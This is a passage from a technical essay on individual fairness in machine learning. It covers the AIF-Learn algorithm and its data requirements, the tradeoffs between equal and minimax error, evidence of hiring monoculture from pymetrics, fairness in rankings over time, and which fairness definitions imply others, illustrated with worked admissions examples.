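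The versions can conflict. If every pupil had a false negative rate of 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.1, Ana's overall error rate would be 0.26 and Cleo's 0.20, because Ana is qualified at more schools. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues for equalising the overall rate, on the grounds that nobody deserves or needs a higher probability of error than anyone else, and that being qualified is no reason for an exception. The argument is strongest where both kinds of error do similar harm, which is rarely the case in admissions or jail decisions.

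*Re-formalization of Individual Fairness* (2023) derives a similar definition from group fairness. It takes the requirement that groups have equal false positive and false negative rates and applies it separately to people with the same non-sensitive features, so "treating alike" means predicting with similar error rates. This "individual equalized odds" compares a man with a woman whose other features match his, whereas AIF compares him with everybody.

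### How AIF-Learn finds a rule

The algorithm in the paper, AIF-Learn, works from a sample of *n* people and *m* tasks, with the correct answer for every person on every task. Leaving out constant factors, it looks for the rules with the lowest average error that keep everyone in the sample near a common rate:

$$\min_{h,\gamma}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad |e_i-\gamma|\le\alpha\ \text{ for every person } i$$

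Solving this directly is hard, so AIF-Learn turns it into a game between a Learner, which picks the rules and γ, and an Auditor, which fines the Learner for unequal treatment. The Auditor can fine it λ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup> per unit by which person *i*'s error rate is too high and λ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup> per unit by which it is too low. The total size of the fines has a limit. The Learner tries to minimise, and the Auditor to maximise,

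$$\frac1n\sum_i e_i+\sum_i\lambda_i^+(e_i-\gamma-\alpha)+\sum_i\lambda_i^-(\gamma-e_i-\alpha)$$

Let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be λ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>+</sup> minus λ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>−</sup>. The part that depends on the rules is then the sum of (1/*n* + *w*<sub>*i*</sub>)*e*<sub>*i*</sub>, so each mistake about person *i* has weight 1/*n* + *w*<sub>*i*</sub>. This is an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples, and the Learner can solve it one task at a time.

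In each round, the Learner passes the weighted examples for each task to a standard learning algorithm that ignores fairness, which returns the best rule for those weights. The Learner also picks the γ that suits it best. The Auditor then checks everyone's error rate, raises the penalties for people who are too far from γ and lowers the others. After many rounds, the algorithm makes a decision by drawing one round at random and applying that round's rule. A standard result about repeated games ensures that average play approaches an equilibrium, in which this mixture of rules nearly satisfies the constraints and has nearly the lowest possible error, even if the rules from single rounds are unfair.

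For the three pupils, every mistake initially has a weight of 1/3. Suppose the Auditor sets *w* to 0.3 for Ben and −0.15 for Ana and Cleo. A mistake about Ben now has a weight of 0.63 and one about Ana 0.18, so the Learner will accept about three extra mistakes about Ana to avoid one about Ben. If there is no way to judge Ben better, the Auditor keeps moving *w* in the same direction. Once Ana's *w* falls to −0.4, her total weight is −0.07, and the Learner gains by getting Ana *wrong*. The constraint is two-sided, so an error rate that is too low violates it as much as one that is too high.

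The Auditor's weights also let the method handle new tasks. Suppose an eleventh school joins. AIF-Learn has stored the weights from every round, so it trains one rule for the new school with each set of weights and mixes these rules as before. It doesn't have to revisit the other ten schools or play the game again. But the new school must supply correct answers for the same pupils who were in the original sample, since the weights are specific to those pupils. A NeurIPS reviewer called this a definite limitation that the draft had not made clear.

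### How much data the guarantee needs

A rule that equalises error rates in a sample might not do so for new people, or on new tasks. Theorem 3.6 covers both at once. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, it requires

$$n\gtrsim\frac{m\,d+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha^2\beta^2},\qquad m\gtrsim\frac{\log(n)\,\log(n/\delta)}{\alpha^4\nu^4}$$

Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class of rules, the largest number of people whom the rules can divide into yes and no in every possible way. ν sets how close the result must be to the best achievable accuracy, and δ controls the chance of an unlucky sample. With samples this large, AIF holds with high probability for the whole population of people and tasks, though with α and β larger by small constant factors. The average error exceeds that of the best fair rule by at most a constant multiple of ν + αβ.

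The fourth powers arise because the algorithm needs roughly log(*n*)/(α²ν²) rounds and uses a fresh batch of about log(*n*/δ)/(α²ν²) tasks in each. The fresh batches keep the Auditor from overfitting its weights to earlier tasks. The required number of people grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but the required number of tasks grows only with logarithms of the number of people, so a large enough sample can satisfy both requirements.

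The samples have to be very large. For linear rules with 20 features (*d* = 21) and α, β and ν all set to 0.1, the formulas give 100 million tasks and 21 trillion people, even without the logarithms and constants. If the institution cares about only 50 fixed tasks, the requirement on the number of tasks no longer applies, and it needs about 10 million people. The NeurIPS reviewer made the same complaint using much looser settings, α = 0.25 and ν = 0.5, which still require thousands of tasks. It's hard to conclude more from the theorem than that the data requirement grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

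### Neighbourhoods as individuals

Kearns and colleagues tested AIF-Learn on Communities and Crime, a data set about American communities that Kearns, Neel and colleagues had used in their work on subgroups. The "individuals" were 200 neighbourhoods, and each of the 50 tasks was to predict a yes-or-no fact about a neighbourhood from 20 features. The algorithm ran for 1,000 rounds.

The baseline for AIF-Learn equalized error rates crudely, by replacing some of the most accurate model's decisions with coin flips. If a coin decides half the time, Ana's error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and Ben's from 0.4 to 0.45, which halves the gap between them. If a coin makes every decision, everyone's error rate is 0.5 and the gap disappears. On the training data, AIF-Learn had lower error than these mixtures at the same level of unfairness.

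The first draft reported results only for the neighbourhoods and tasks used in training. A reviewer objected that this left the paper's main claim, that fairness carries over to new cases, untested. Kearns and colleagues added a test on 200 other neighbourhoods and 25 other tasks. Models that were fairer in training were also fairer on new data, and the loss in moving to new data was much smaller than the theory predicts. The comparison with the theory shows little, however, because Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are vacuous at this size. After seeing early results of the test, the reviewer still thought the loss was significant, and asked whether fairness violations above 0.5 meant that some individuals did worse than under random guessing.

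The experiment uses data on neighbourhoods, not on people applying for something, and nobody is wronged when a model mispredicts a fact about a neighbourhood. The experiment provides evidence that the algorithm can equalise error rates on real data, but little evidence about whether an institution could assemble suitable data on people.

### Equal errors or low errors?

The same reviewer raised a more basic objection, asking whether people whom a system judges badly have a complaint because it judged others better or because it judged them badly. Suppose people suffer harm once their error rate exceeds 0.3. By that standard, the unconstrained model was among the fairest in the experiments, because it harmed the fewest individuals. The model that did best on AIF had an error rate of almost 0.4 for everyone.

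This is the effect of the negative weight. If no available rule can bring Ben's error below 0.4, exact equality requires raising Ana's and Cleo's errors to 0.4 as well. That doubles the average error from 0.2 to 0.4 without reducing Ben's.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) observes this problem with groups, where equalising error rates may artificially inflate errors for those that are easier to predict. It proposes minimising the largest group error rate instead. No group then has a higher error rate than it would under equal rates, because if all groups can have a rate of 0.4, the lowest achievable maximum is at most 0.4. Another reviewer described AIF as "group fairness with group sizes of one", and on that reading the same argument applies to individuals. Minimax leaves the three pupils with error rates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4.

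Minimax depends only on the highest error rate, so rates of 0.1, 0.39 and 0.4 satisfy it just as well as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) therefore minimises the worst error rate first, then the second worst without raising the worst, and so on.

Equalising error rates can even hurt people in the groups it is supposed to help. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives a diabetes screening example in which making the best decision for each patient misses fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes, a lower rate than for White patients. Screening White patients whose risk is above 0.9% and Asian patients whose risk is above 2.5% brings both miss rates to 0.7%. But some White patients are then screened although their risk is too low to justify it, and some Asian patients at fairly high risk are not screened.

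There is still a case for equality. If Ben is harder to predict because nobody collected good data on pupils like him, that difficulty is a weak excuse for his higher error rate. An equality rule prevents the schools from using their greater accuracy on Ana until they can judge Ben just as accurately. A minimax rule also makes them try to reduce Ben's error rate, but only as far as the available data allow. Equality works as an incentive only if the schools can get better data. If they can't, it just makes Ana's treatment worse.

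The reviewer thought that the paper's results would also apply to an upper limit on everyone's error rate. In the game, that means removing the penalties for error rates that are too low and fixing γ in advance, so that no weight can become negative. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and if it is too strict for the data, no rule will satisfy it.

### Which decisions count, and who knows the right answer?

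An average over tasks can hide what happens within one of them. A recruitment system's only mistakes might be to reject qualified women for posts as doctors and qualified men for posts as nurses. If it makes equally many of each mistake, and everyone applies for both kinds of post, men and women can have identical individual error rates. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same example to explain why auditors should look at each job separately. In its data on one vendor's hiring algorithms, the recommendation rates over all applications were 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants. The ratio of these rates is well above the four-fifths threshold below which American regulators start to suspect discrimination. Yet for 10.62% of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants fell below that threshold, with gaps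 too large to attribute to chance.

The average also weights a mistake by how often the task comes up, regardless of how serious the mistake is. If 𝒬 consists of one mortgage application and nine advertisements, a person wrongly refused the mortgage has an error rate of 0.1, and so does a person who sees one irrelevant advertisement for shoes. An institution could give more probability to the tasks that matter, but then 𝒬 is a value judgement, much as the metric is in *Fairness Through Awareness*. The choice of 𝒬 may also be open to abuse, because whoever makes it can shrink every gap in error rates by adding many easy tasks on which nobody is misjudged. With ninety such tasks added to the ten schools, Ben's rate falls to 0.04 and Ana's to 0.01.

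For many important decisions, there is no distribution of tasks. A defendant usually has one bail hearing, and if a harmless blue man is jailed, the accuracy of the advertisements he used to see does not make up for that error.

AIF also takes the correct answers as given, so it needs the WYSIWYG assumption for the outcomes of every task. A model that perfectly predicts biased arrest records satisfies AIF with α = β = 0. AIF-Learn's data requirement makes this problem worse, because the sample must include whether each pupil would have succeeded at each of the ten schools, and a pupil attends only one. Someone has to guess the other nine outcomes, usually from the same grades and test scores that were misleading about Ben.

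An average of separate error rates doesn't capture how some tasks interfere with each other. Metric definitions have trouble with this too. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) proves that rules which each satisfy the Lipschitz condition can together violate it when they compete for the same person. Suppose a web page has room for one advertisement, and toy advertisements take priority over job advertisements. Without competition, two equally qualified people would each see the job advertisement 80% of the time. But one is a parent, and the toy advertisement takes the space half the time for parents and never for the other person. The parent's chance of seeing the job advertisement falls to 40%, even though the employer treated the two alike and the toy seller had good reason to treat them differently.

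### When the same people lose everywhere

The case for looking at a person's whole record is strongest when the same few people receive most of the errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) gives an example with two decision-makers and four people. In one scenario, both models misclassify Alice and Bob and classify the other two correctly. In another, each person is misclassified by exactly one model. Each model misclassifies two of the four people in both scenarios, so an audit of either model alone would find no difference between the scenarios. The individual error rates are 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the first scenario and 0.5 for everyone in the second, and only the second satisfies AIF with a small α and β.

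Hiring data suggest that something like the first scenario happens in practice. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants by their performance in online games. The records cover 3.4 million applicants to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Each position had a model that recommended some applicants, and the rest were unlikely to reach a human recruiter. Applicants played the games at most once every 330 days, so different employers' models used the same results.

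On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If everyone faced that risk independently at each position, about one in 6,000 people who applied to ten positions would be rejected from all ten. The actual share was 4%. Part of this difference may arise because some positions reject far more people than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also compared the data with a baseline that allows for this, and the share of people rejected everywhere exceeded it for every number of applications. When they ran the same comparison on an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, rejections were spread about as they would be if the firms' decisions were independent.

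They then had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, whether or not the applicants had applied for those jobs. The least favoured applicant still got a recommendation from 52 models, or 11%. But when the simulated applicants applied only to jobs connected to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections were independent.

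A table of 939 people by 495 models is very nearly the data AIF requires, but it lacks the correct answers. It shows that pymetrics rejected some people far more often than others, but not whether those people would have done the jobs badly. If they would have, error rates could be equal even though rejection rates were not.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm makes exclusion more likely. When there are more candidates than jobs, some people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. If we know nothing about the algorithms, every possible set of candidates left without a job is equally likely in both cases. This argument fits a market with a fixed number of jobs better than it fits pymetrics, whose models can recommend any number of people. The paper also points out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when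 all outcomes depend on one algorithm. This matters a good deal for AIF because AIF-Learn needs one party to hold the data for every task and set every rule. A vendor like pymetrics could do this for its 156 clients, who could not do it separately.

### Fairness averaged over time

The idea of judging fairness over a series of decisions is older than AIF. A NeurIPS reviewer traced it to a 2014 paper by Zhang and Shah on sequential decisions. It has been developed for practical use mostly in rankings, where a single decision cannot be fair even in principle. If two flats on a rental site are equally good, one must still appear above the other, and the top result gets most of the attention.

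Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, propose to settle the account over many searches. For each subject *i*, they add up the attention *A*<sub>*i*</sub> that it has received and the relevance *R*<sub>*i*</sub> that it has had, where relevance stands for how much attention it deserved. A sequence of rankings is fair if the ratio of attention to relevance is the same for everyone. With both quantities scaled to the same total, unfairness is

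$$\sum_{i}|A_i-R_i|$$

Suppose two hosts have relevance 0.6 and 0.4, and searchers look only at the top result. Always ranking the more relevant host first gives the hosts attention of 5 and 0 after five searches, when they deserved 3 and 2. Unfairness is 4 and keeps growing. Biega and colleagues' method instead chooses each new ranking to keep cumulative unfairness as small as possible. Here it alternates between the hosts, starting with the more relevant one, so after five searches they have received 3 and 2.

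This gives searchers a worse ranking whenever the weaker host comes first, so the method lets the platform set a minimum quality for each ranking, as a fraction of the quality of the best order. By the paper's measure, putting the weaker host first yields 62% of the best quality. If the platform requires 80%, the weaker host can never come first, and the unfairness grows as it would without any correction.

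In tests on Airbnb listings, with review scores as relevance, ranking by score alone made unfairness rise steadily over 20,000 repeated searches. Without a quality limit, the method brought unfairness back close to zero at regular intervals, each as many searches long as there were listings (3,944 in Boston). When only the top result gets attention, a host may therefore have to wait thousands of searches before their listing's total attention matches its relevance. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness often has to be assessed along the way as well as at the end, and they distinguish long-term fairness from versions that must hold at all times or periodically. AIF has no such versions because it treats tasks as random draws with no order, so it does not distinguish a pupil whose four wrong rejections all come first from one whose four all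 come last.

Average individual fairness (AIF) and Biega and colleagues' equity of attention both compare individuals' averages over many decisions. AIF equalises people's error rates regardless of what they deserve, while equity of attention gives more attention to people who deserve more. AIF requires trusting the answers treated as correct, and equity of attention requires trusting the platform's own relevance scores. If those scores are biased, attention allocated in proportion to them will be biased too. Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention when a platform suspects bias that it cannot correct.

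The running total adds up everyone's shortfall, so one person's large loss counts the same as many small ones. *What's in a Query* (2025) instead looks at the worst-off individual and compares whole distributions of attention and relevance, since two people can have the same average when one gets steady attention and the other gets all or nothing. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that when a version of the measure is applied to one user's list at a time, moving a more relevant item above a less relevant one never worsens the score. Ranking by relevance therefore comes out as fairest, even though averaging over time was meant to correct that practice.

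Attention may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) replaces it with the income that providers earn from being seen, and requires cumulative income to be proportional to relevance. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026), on platforms that match users with each other, notes that meeting a fair exposure target doesn't necessarily keep users on the site. Unpopular users can leave because their fair share of exposure is still too small.

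When people arrive at different times, the outcome depends on when a rule starts counting benefits. In an example from *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), Alice has been receiving resources for ten rounds when Bob arrives. A rule that equalises lifetime totals may then favour Bob for many rounds so he can catch up, even though Alice took nothing from him while he was absent. Giving less weight to older benefits shortens Bob's advantage. Biega and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the attention a host has received with the attention the host has deserved, since both are zero for a new host.

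## Which definition is stronger, and does any imply another?

One definition implies another if every rule that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Showing this requires a proof, but one counterexample is enough to refute it.

The result also depends on the metric. Chances equal to test scores satisfy the Lipschitz condition on scores but, because of Ana and Ben, not on true preparedness. Chances equal to preparedness would satisfy the condition on preparedness but not on scores, since Ben's and Cleo's chances would differ by 0.28 and their scores by only 0.10. So the same definition under two metrics can give two requirements, neither of which implies the other. If one metric never gives a larger distance than the other, however, a rule that is Lipschitz under the smaller distances is also Lipschitz under the larger ones. To compare the definitions themselves, we have to hold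 the metric fixed.

### One threshold or every threshold

Friedler and colleagues modelled (ε, ε′)-fairness on the Lipschitz condition. The two are equivalent if ε′ equals ε and the requirement holds at every ε. Under a Lipschitz rule, two people's chances differ by no more than the distance between them. People at most ε apart therefore have chances that differ by at most ε, so the rule is (ε, ε)-fair. Conversely, if a rule is (ε, ε)-fair at every ε, we can set ε to the distance between any two people. Their chances then differ by at most that distance, which is the Lipschitz condition.

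A regulator who fixes a single threshold requires less than the Lipschitz condition does. With ε and ε′ both at 0.05, two people at distance zero may have chances that differ by 0.05, which the Lipschitz condition does not allow. People more than 0.05 apart may receive any decisions. No two of the four applicants have test scores within 0.05 of each other, so every rule is (0.05, 0.05)-fair on their scores.

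Chains of similar people limit this freedom. Suppose a college has applicants with every score from 0 to 1. The threshold does not directly constrain two applicants who are 0.12 apart, but three steps of 0.04 lead from one to the other, and the chance can change by at most 0.05 at each step. Their chances can therefore differ by at most 0.15. In general, for such a population,

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\varepsilon'\left\lceil\frac{d(x,y)}{\varepsilon}\right\rceil$$

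where the brackets mean rounding up. If ε′ equals ε, the right-hand side is always less than *d*(*x*, *y*) + ε. A single threshold then guarantees the Lipschitz condition with a slack of ε, which is a small loss if ε is small.

The Lipschitz condition implies (ε, ε′)-fairness when ε′ is at least ε, but not when ε′ is smaller. For example, if each person's chance equals their score, the chances are not (0.10, 0.05)-fair, because Ben and Cleo are 0.10 apart and their chances also differ by 0.10. Wu and colleagues note that neither kind of definition "fully subsumes the other". Drawing one random cut-off for everyone preserves both kinds on average over the draws, because the probability that two people get different decisions equals the difference in their chances.

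The strength of the Lipschitz condition also depends on how it compares chances. Dwork and colleagues prove that the relative ℓ∞ version implies the total variation version. Let *t* be the relative ℓ∞ distance between two people's distributions *P* and *Q*. The total variation distance is the sum of *P*(*a*) − *Q*(*a*) over the outcomes that are more likely under *P*. For each of these, *Q*(*a*) is at least *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>*P*(*a*), so

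$$D_{\mathrm{tv}}(P,Q)\le(1-e^{-t})\sum_a P(a)=1-e^{-t}\le t$$

If *t* is within the allowed distance, the total variation distance must be too. The reverse is not always true. Ben's and Cleo's chances of 0.6 and 0.5 satisfy the total variation version but not the version that uses *t*.

### Must different people get different treatment?

Friedler and colleagues use a one-sided limit to define fairness and a two-sided limit to define an individual fairness mechanism. Such a mechanism must satisfy

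$$|d(x,y)-D(f(x),f(y))|\le\delta'$$

for every pair. The upper half of this limit is the Lipschitz condition with slack δ′. If δ′ is zero, the mechanism preserves every distance exactly and is therefore Lipschitz.

When δ′ is positive, neither requirement implies the other. Suppose the college gives Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev chances of 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30. No distance between two applicants changes by more than 0.05, so this is a mechanism with δ′ = 0.05. But it breaks the exact Lipschitz condition, because Ben's and Cleo's chances differ by 0.15 and their scores differ by only 0.10. A coin flip for everyone satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but it qualifies as a mechanism only if δ′ is at least 0.5, because it reduces the distance between Ana and Dev from 0.5 to 0.

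The paper also requires a mechanism to be "rich", meaning that every possible decision goes to somebody. This excludes constant rules, which were already excluded. Taken literally, it also excludes every rule for a finite list of applicants if the decisions are probabilities, because finitely many people cannot receive every probability between 0 and 1.

The lower half of the limit does not contribute to fairness as the paper defines it. The bound in Theorem 4.1, ε′ = ε + δ + δ′, uses only the upper half. The coin flip is (ε, 0)-fair at every ε, the best possible score, although the framework does not count it as a way of achieving fairness. The lower half makes the rule informative, and Dwork and colleagues rely on the loss function for that.

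### Definitions that allow exceptions

Every Lipschitz rule satisfies approximate metric-fairness, because no pair fails. Rothblum and Yona note that setting α to zero recovers the exact requirement, if the slack γ is also zero. For a finite population, a small enough α has the same effect. Four applicants form six pairs, so if we count each pair once, any α below 1/6 allows no failures.

Neither approximate metric-fairness nor (ε, ε′)-fairness at one threshold implies the other, because they allow different violations. Consider a college that admits Ana and Ben outright and rejects Cleo and Dev, and measure distance by preparedness. This rule is (0.05, 0.05)-fair, because Ana and Ben are the only pair within 0.05 and they get the same decision. But it breaks the Lipschitz condition for the four pairs with one admitted and one rejected applicant, so it needs an α of at least 4/6. If the college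 instead sets each applicant's chance of admission equal to their test score, only the pair of Ana and Ben breaks the condition, so an α of 1/6 is enough. But this rule is not (0.05, 0.05)-fair, because Ana and Ben are within 0.05 of each other and their chances differ by more than 0.05.

Metric multifairness, which compares average gaps in treatment with average distances over chosen sets of pairs, also follows from the Lipschitz condition. If no pair's gap exceeds its distance, the average gap over a set can't exceed the average distance. The converse fails because other pairs in a set can offset a pair whose gap exceeds its distance.

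Approximate metric-fairness gives a weaker form of the same guarantee. Take a set that contains a share *s* of all pairs. At most α/*s* of its pairs can fail, and each failure can add at most 1 to the excess, so

$$\text{average gap}\le\text{average distance}+\gamma+\frac{\alpha}{s}$$

With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, a set containing a fifth of all pairs has an average excess of at most 0.10. For a set containing only 1% of the pairs, the limit is above 1 and gives no protection, since every pair in the set could fail. A multifair rule can protect such small sets if the collection includes them.

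### Yes/no decisions

Two yes/no decisions differ by either 0 or 1. The Lipschitz condition therefore requires any two people less than 1 apart to get the same decision. The largest distance between the four applicants' scores is 0.5, so the college must admit all four or reject all four.

Some versions of the condition are looser because they multiply the distance by a constant *L*. A yes/no rule must then treat two people alike if they are closer than 1/*L*. With *L* = 10, the cut-off at 0.55 passes, because Ben and Cleo are exactly 0.10 apart. But Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues point out in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (2025) that no constant helps on a population without gaps, where a chain of people links any two individuals and each person is arbitrarily similar to the next. If a rule admits one person and rejects another, the decision must change somewhere along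 the chain between them. The two people on either side of that change can be so similar that *L* times their distance is less than 1, but their decisions differ by 1, which violates the condition. The only yes/no rules that satisfy it are therefore those that give everyone the same decision.

For yes/no decisions, the Lipschitz condition is a distance threshold. Ben-David and colleagues describe the original definition this way in one passage, calling a rule unfair if two people within a distance *t* get different decisions. This description is inaccurate for rules that assign chances, because Dwork and colleagues allow similar people to have slightly different chances.

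Friedler and colleagues conclude more broadly that discrete decisions rule out fairness. According to their Theorem 4.2, even if records match reality closely, a rule that chooses from a list of separate decisions and uses each at least once cannot be (ε, ε′)-fair for any ε′ below 1, however small ε is.

The rule that admits only Ana and Ben is a counterexample. Suppose the college can see preparedness perfectly and admits everyone above 0.55. The rule admits some people and rejects others, and the only two people within 0.05 of each other both get in. It is therefore (0.05, 0.05)-fair, and even (0.05, 0)-fair.

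The proof starts from one person and widens a circle until it reaches somebody with a different decision. It then assumes that some small circle near the edge contains two people with different decisions. The nearest person to Ana with a different decision is Cleo, 0.30 away, but nobody else is within 0.05 of Cleo, so no such small circle exists. The paper justifies the step by calling the rule injective, which would mean that no two people receive the same decision, but that is impossible for a yes/no rule applied to more than two people.

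The theorem holds exactly when the population has no gaps, meaning that a chain of people, each at most ε from the next, connects any two members. A chain then leads from any admitted person to any rejected one, and two neighbours on it must get different decisions, so no rule that uses both decisions is (ε, ε′)-fair for an ε′ below 1. If the population instead splits into clusters more than ε apart, a college can admit one cluster and reject the rest without treating any two people within ε of each other differently.

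When the four applicants are sorted by preparedness, the gaps between neighbours are 0.02, 0.28 and 0.20. For any ε below 0.28, the college can admit Ana and Ben and reject the other two. If ε is 0.28 or more, the links connect all four applicants, so the college must treat them alike.

How much this exception matters depends on who counts in the population. A small college may find a gap among its real applicants, but it cannot guarantee that next year's applicants will leave a gap in the same place. If the rule has to be fair to every possible applicant, there is no gap, because possible scores lie just above and just below any cut-off. With thousands of real applicants and one test score, gaps are also likely to be tiny. Theorem 4.2 is therefore false as stated, but it is a reasonable warning about large institutions.

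Randomisation removes the problem only if the college has enough rules to draw from. Wu and colleagues consider a college that picks one of *N* yes/no rules at random, with equal probability. If any of these rules admits some people and rejects others, and the population has no gaps, nearly identical people fall on either side of that rule's boundary. The college draws that rule with probability 1/*N*, and when it does, those people get different decisions. The Lipschitz condition can therefore hold only with a slack of at least 1/*N*. A college that draws a cut-off from 100 equally spaced values needs a slack of about 0.01, and no finite list of rules brings the slack to zero.

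Exact fairness in chances implies approximate fairness in decisions. Any single cut-off separates some similar people, but most draws of the cut-off treat most similar people alike. If the chances are Lipschitz, any two people within 0.05 of each other get different decisions in at most 5% of draws, so a draw splits at most 5% of such pairs on average. By Markov's inequality, at least three draws in four split fewer than 20% of them. Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for every method of drawing rules that preserves the Lipschitz condition on average.

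### Equal error rates and similar treatment

Neither average individual fairness (AIF) nor the Lipschitz condition implies the other. To see that the Lipschitz condition doesn't imply AIF, suppose all ten schools reject everybody. Each school gives everyone the same decision, so its rule is Lipschitz under any metric. But a rejection is a mistake only if the pupil was qualified. Ana and Ben were qualified at eight schools and Cleo at five, so their error rates are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. These rates are too far apart to satisfy AIF with α = 0.1 and β = 0.

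Rejecting everybody satisfies the versions of AIF that count only one kind of mistake, because every pupil who is qualified somewhere has a false negative rate of 1 and every pupil who is unqualified somewhere has a false positive rate of 0. Another Lipschitz rule violates both versions. If each school sets admission chances equal to test scores, Ana's false positive rate is 0.80 and Cleo's is 0.50, while their false negative rates are 0.20 and 0.50. This rule also preserves every distance between test scores, so even the two-sided limit does not make error rates equal.

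For the opposite direction, suppose two students, Eva and Finn, are 0.02 apart and qualified for both schools they apply to.

| Student | School A | School B | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | Rejected | Admitted | 1/2 |
| Finn | Admitted | Rejected | 1/2 |

Eva and Finn have equal error rates, so AIF holds with α and β both zero. But they get opposite decisions at each school, even though they are only 0.02 apart. A population of 500 students like Eva and 500 like Finn would break the condition for about half of all pairs at each school, so AIF does not imply approximate metric-fairness with a small α either. It also doesn't imply metric multifairness, because the average gap in decisions over all pairs is about 0.5, while the average distance is at most 0.02.

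A rule that never makes a mistake also satisfies AIF, because everyone's error rate is zero, but it can violate the Lipschitz condition. If a school's true standard is 0.60, a perfect rule admits a student at 0.61 and rejects one at 0.59. The students differ by 0.02 but the decisions differ by 1, so the correct decision changes too abruptly to satisfy the condition.

*Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2022) lists AIF among the variants of individual fairness and calls it "a similar notion". AIF and the Lipschitz condition both give guarantees to individuals instead of groups, but AIF is not mathematically a variant of the Lipschitz condition, since it uses no metric and neither definition implies the other. Kearns and colleagues more accurately present AIF as a combination of statistical and individual fairness.

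There is a partial implication between people whose correct answers mostly agree. Suppose every school's rule is Lipschitz, and let *q* be the share of schools at which exactly one of two pupils is qualified. Where the correct answers agree, the probabilities of a mistake differ by exactly as much as the chances of admission. At the other schools they can differ by at most 1. It follows that

$$|e(x)-e(y)|\le\text{average distance}+q$$

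Suppose Ana and Ben are qualified at the same eight schools, so *q* is zero. If all ten schools used Lipschitz rules on test scores, their error rates could differ by at most 0.20. The actual rates are 0.1 and 0.4, so at least one school must have violated the Lipschitz condition. An auditor can therefore sometimes detect a violation from error rates alone. But the inequality limits differences only between people who are close and have similar correct answers, whereas AIF compares everyone.

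Flipping a coin for every decision always satisfies both definitions, and Kearns and colleagues use this rule to prove that a solution exists. Doing better while satisfying both can be difficult. In the earlier example, a single college wants to admit Ana and Ben but not Cleo and Dev. If everyone must have the same error rate *γ*, Ana and Ben get in with probability 1 − *γ*, and Cleo and Dev with probability *γ*. Because Ben's and Cleo's test scores are 0.10 apart, the Lipschitz condition requires |1 − 2*γ*| to be at most 0.10, so *γ* must be at least 0.45. The Lipschitz condition alone allows an average loss as low as 0.35, and AIF alone allows zero. Together they allow no less than 0.45, only slightly better than the coin's 0.50.

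### Could one applicant prove a violation?

Ben-David and colleagues compare definitions by asking what evidence would show that a rule breaks them. They imagine a university rejecting an applicant who later graduates with distinction elsewhere. The degree suggests that the university made a mistake. It would be better evidence of unfairness if the university had admitted the applicant's friend from the same school with lower grades.

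They build two requirements from this idea. A fairness definition has to compare people, so a rule applied to only one person can't be unfair. An individual definition must also have finite evidence, meaning there is some number *k* such that whenever a rule is unfair, its decisions about some group of at most *k* people are enough to prove it. If another population contains the same people, and its rule gives them the same decisions, that rule must be unfair too.

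The Lipschitz condition meets this standard with *k* = 2. If Ben gets in, Cleo does not and they are 0.10 apart, the condition is violated regardless of the other applicants. Statistical parity fails the standard. Ten rejected women and ten admitted men don't prove a violation, because the population could also contain ten admitted women and ten rejected men, which would make the rates equal. The same is true of any finite set of people. If we add, for each of them, someone from the same group with the opposite decision, every group's rate becomes 50%. If the added people also have the same correct outcomes as the originals, the error rates become equal as well.

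Ben-David and colleagues classify seven definitions. They also record whether each one depends on the correct outcomes and whether it identifies who was treated worse.

| Definition | People needed as evidence | Uses correct outcomes? | Identifies who was treated worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition | 2 | No | No |
| Similar treatment of people whom experts have linked as similar | 2 | No | No |
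| No less qualified person preferred to a more qualified one | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Convexity | Number of features + 2 | No | Yes |
| Statistical parity | No finite number | No | No |
| Equal false positive and false negative rates | No finite number | Yes | No |
| Equal chances for the qualified members of each group | No finite number | Yes | Yes |

Their own proposal, convexity, requires a college to admit anyone whose features lie between those of people it admits. Suppose it admits three applicants whose grades in two subjects are (9, 5), (5, 9) and (9, 9), and rejects one with (8, 8). The rejected applicant lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so these four decisions are enough to show a violation. Convexity requires no metric, but it assumes that a higher value of any feature never makes an applicant less qualified.

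They think a useful individual definition should identify who has been wronged, because that person may want to sue or appeal. A violation of the Lipschitz condition only shows that Ben and Cleo were treated too differently. If everybody prefers admission, it is easy to tell that Cleo is the one with a complaint. In advertising, where people want different things, identifying the wronged person may not be easy.

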